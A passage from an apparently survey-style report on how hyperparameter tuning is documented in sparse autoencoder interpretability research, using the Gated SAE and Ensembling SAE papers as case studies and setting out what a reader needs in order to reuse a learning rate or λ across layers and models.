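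| Lieberum and colleagues | Bandwidth at several layers and sites | Every layer and site of two models | Several λ at each place | Main text |
| Gadgil and colleagues | One-layer model | One layer each of two larger models | One layer per model | Appendix |

All of these teams addressed tuning, and the early warnings were fairly clear. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues reported that their pipeline worked less well on MLP layers, and in early 2024 Bloom told readers to expect to retune for another model or another part of the same model. Later teams ran much larger experiments but mostly discussed tuning in appendices.

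The record is weakest on the values that teams tried and rejected. Dunefsky and colleagues, for example, candidly describe choosing their settings largely by trial and error, but another team would need a list of the trials to build on that work.

### The Gated SAE exchange

The Gated SAE paper appeared in April 2024 and compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs on three language models. Learning rates matter here because a poorly tuned baseline makes a new method look better than it is. A reader working on related methods at OpenAI commented on the forum post announcing the paper, asking whether the team had swept learning rates for both the baseline and Gated SAEs.

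Arthur Conmy, one of the two lead authors, replied that they had used a learning rate of 0.0003 for all the Gated SAEs and for the ordinary SAEs on the one-layer model, having chosen it from a sweep of the ordinary SAE on that model. On Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, he said, they had raised the rate for the ordinary SAEs to 0.001 or 0.00075 because of the division by the activation norm. They saw no difference between those two values, so they did not sweep further. He added that the revised paper would state all the values.

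The team apparently never swept the learning rate for the Gated SAE, which used the baseline's value. On the one-layer model, this should favour the baseline, if anything. On the larger models, the effect is harder to judge because the only check compared two fairly similar rates, and only for the baseline.

The reply also differs from what the team had written elsewhere. One preprint version of the paper lists 0.001 for every ordinary SAE. According to Conmy, the one-layer SAEs used 0.0003, and the attention-output SAEs in the paper's first figure used 0.00075.

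Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the promise in the conference version. An appendix repeats the reply almost word for word, including that the sweep covered only the one-layer baseline. Their tables list the learning rate, λ, width, L0 and share of live latents for each Pythia and Gemma run. Few other SAE papers report this much detail, and the comparisons between layers earlier in this report required it.

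Even so, someone who tried to reuse the settings from the conference version could go wrong in three places:

- **Width.** The appendix gives most ordinary SAEs 131,072 latents and most Gated SAEs 196,608. The tables, a figure caption and a reply on the forum all have these the other way round, so the appendix has probably swapped them.
- **Division by the norm.** The equation for the ordinary loss in the main text does not include it. A reader has to find it in the appendix to know what λ means for the larger models.
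- **Averaging.** The code behind the tables averaged the squared error over the activation's dimensions. The conference version omits the note explaining this, and its pseudocode for the Gated loss sums the error. Anyone who combines that pseudocode with a λ from the tables would make the penalty about 3,000 times too weak on Gemma-7B's residual stream, which has 3,072 dimensions.

The tables also show that the team did more tuning at layer 20, the layer in the paper's first figure, than at other layers. They list 88 ordinary SAEs for Gemma-7B, with 33 at layer 20 and between 15 and 20 at each of the other three layers. For attention outputs, the team lists ten values of λ at layer 20 and three at each of the other layers. Trying more values makes finding a good one more likely, so differences between layers may partly reflect how many SAEs the team trained at each.

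Another reply in the thread said that the Gemma-7B SAEs had little trouble with dead latents, except at layer 27. This is true of most of the Gated SAEs, but at layer 6 of the residual stream, none of the nine ordinary SAEs in the tables kept more than 39% of its latents alive.

### One search on a one-layer model, reused in 2025

A year later, one-layer tuning was still in use. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, first posted in 2025, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined several SAEs trained on the same activations and compared these ensembles with a single wider SAE. In the main text they write that they swept hyperparameters for the base SAE and chose those with an explained variance closest to 90%. A reader could easily take this to mean a full sweep on each model.

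The appendix describes something narrower:

| Model | Layer | Type of SAE | What the team searched | Learning rate | Width | Sparsity setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 1 | ReLU | Learning rate, λ and width | 0.0003 | 16,384 | λ = 0.75 |
| Pythia-160M | 8 | TopK | K | 0.0003 (reused) | 16,128 | K = 128 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | JumpReLU | λ | 0.0003 (reused) | 16,128 | λ = 0.75 |
| Pythia-70M | 4 | ReLU | Nothing (values from earlier papers) | 0.0001 | 32,768 | λ = 0.1 |

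GELU-1L, the one-layer model, has 3.1 million parameters, and Gemma 2 2B has about 700 times as many. The learning rate carried over from the smaller model to the larger, and from a ReLU SAE to a JumpReLU one. λ is 0.75 on both models, but Gadgil and colleagues searched for it separately on each, so this is not a case of transfer. The two values also have different meanings, because the Gemma value multiplies an L0 penalty.

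There is a reasonable case for the procedure. Gao and colleagues found that the highest usable learning rate falls as an SAE gets wider, but Gadgil and colleagues kept the width almost constant across the first three models, which removes one known reason to change the rate. They also trained for only 800 million tokens, and short runs tend to favour higher rates. It is therefore not surprising that their rate on Gemma 2 2B is about four times that of Gemma Scope, which used at least five times as many tokens. The base SAEs explained 87.5%, 90.6% and 92.0% of the variance on the three models, so the search for a sparsity setting came close to its target each time.

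The team tried only a learning rate of 0.0003 on the two larger models, so we can't tell whether it was a good rate there. This could matter for the main comparison, where the baseline was a wider SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble, usually eight times the base width. By Gao and colleagues' rule, the wider SAE's highest usable rate would be about a third of the base SAE's. If both were trained at the same rate, and that rate was already near the base SAE's limit, the comparison would favour the ensemble.

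### Why the record is thin

Sweeps on large models take a lot of compute. Using four of Google's TPU chips, Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed about 7 hours to train an SAE on the one-layer model and about 47 hours at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. Testing every pairing of five λ values and three learning rates at all 12 combinations of layer and site on Gemma-7B would take 180 runs. If each took 47 hours, the sweep would occupy four chips for almost a year.

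Cost and training time are much weaker explanations for small models. Bloom put the cost of a 20-hour run on GPT-2 small at about $10. At that rate, training SAEs with five values of λ at all 12 layers would cost about $90 using the later procedure, which took 3 hours per SAE. Gadgil and colleagues trained an SAE on Pythia-70M in 21 minutes, so they could have tested 25 combinations of settings on one GPU in under nine hours. On Gemma 2 2B, testing three more learning rates would have taken about 33 hours, while training a single boosted ensemble, in which each SAE learns from the errors of the previous ones, took 125 hours.

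Teams could report the tuning runs they have already done without using more compute for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that their preliminary experiments used twice as much compute as the experiments in their paper, and those runs presumably included settings that failed. Teams can also choose settings with less compute than a full sweep requires. In a 2024 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic recommended extrapolating from small experiments, especially as training requires more compute, though it warned that a lower loss does not always mean more useful latents.

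A team that trains at only one layer can't see whether λ behaves differently at others, and has no values to compare across layers. This applies to Bricken and colleagues, whose model had only one layer, and to some extent to Gao and colleagues, whose main runs used one depth per model.

But half of the works in the table above cover several layers of the same model, so the researchers could see how the layers differed. Single-layer studies can run into the same problem when they change models. Gadgil and colleagues used one layer of each model, but carried a learning rate between models with different numbers of dimensions and different activation sizes.

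Two layers can have almost identical sparsity-fidelity curves even if one needed five times the λ of the other. The plots in the Gated SAE paper leave out λ, so only the tables show how much it varied.

Plotting results against L0 allows a fair comparison between designs whose λ values are not comparable. However, the plot doesn't help readers choose λ. Labeling each point with its λ value or listing the values in an appendix table would fix that.

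Until early 2024, authors may not have known about the difficulties of tuning. Even Bloom learned from Georg Lang how activation norms could affect the penalty. The post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* predicts that tuning will get easier, because the new training methods seemed less sensitive to their settings.

It is much less plausible for the Gated SAE paper. Conmy and Neel Nanda had mentored Bloom's project and co-wrote the paper, which followed about three months later. The team also tried to improve transfer by dividing by the norm, which suggests that it expected some trouble. By August 2024, when Gemma Scope explained why it rescaled the inputs, anyone who read the main SAE papers could have known about the problem.

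**Informal advice.** Many practical lessons first appeared in posts, comments and research updates. In its February 2024 update, Anthropic said it was unlikely to write papers about some of the minor points included, and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Its January 2025 update, which contains the JumpReLU recipe from the previous section, opens with the same request. The forum post *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* reports that Adam killed too many latents in the first few steps and that a brief learning-rate warmup fixed this. Bloom credits most of his speed-up to advice from Anthropic and other researchers, and had heard about ghost gradients only a week before publishing.

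Someone who reads only conference papers would therefore miss a lot, although all of these posts were public. Informal publication can also be faster and easier to correct. A reader found the bug in Bloom's ghost gradients within a day, and the answer to the question about learning rates later became part of a paper. However, a comment is hard to find and may describe only the runs the commenter had in mind.

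The evidence here doesn't support the less charitable explanation that authors say little about tuning because a weak baseline makes their method look better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their baseline 50% more latents, chose the one-layer learning rate for it, and published runs in which it did badly for reasons unrelated to its design. Gadgil and colleagues disclosed their shortcuts in an appendix.

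Most of the gaps probably exist because large sweeps take a lot of compute and reviewers do not require a record of small ones. The checklist for the conference where the Gated SAE paper appeared includes a question about whether a submission specifies its hyperparameters and says how the team chose them, and the full details can go in an appendix. A team can truthfully answer yes without having tested a setting at more than one layer.

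### What a reader needs in order to reuse a setting

Four pieces of information would let another team decide whether a hyperparameter value is worth copying. The last column shows how much of this information the conference version of the Gated SAE paper gives for ordinary SAEs on the MLP output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B.

| Information | Why it matters | What the paper provides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss, including sums, averages and divisors | Determines what λ means | Division by the norm in the appendix, no mention of averaging |
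| Input scaling | Determines how activation size affects λ, thresholds and bandwidth | No rescaling of inputs mentioned |
| λ and the resulting L0 at each layer and site | Shows whether λ transfers | λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 56.8 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ gives 26.0, at a learning rate of 0.00075 |
| Ranges tried, including failures | Shows whether the chosen value is near the best or merely the first that worked | λ from 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ and two learning rates, without the preliminary runs |

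The safest way to report the loss is to publish the code that computes it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues could not release theirs, and pseudocode is a good substitute only if it matches the training code, including how the loss is averaged. For input scaling, a team should report the number it divided the inputs by at each layer and which tokens it excluded when computing that number.

L0 should be reported with the share of latents still alive, because L0 alone may not show the kind of latent death that affected many of the Gemma-7B runs.
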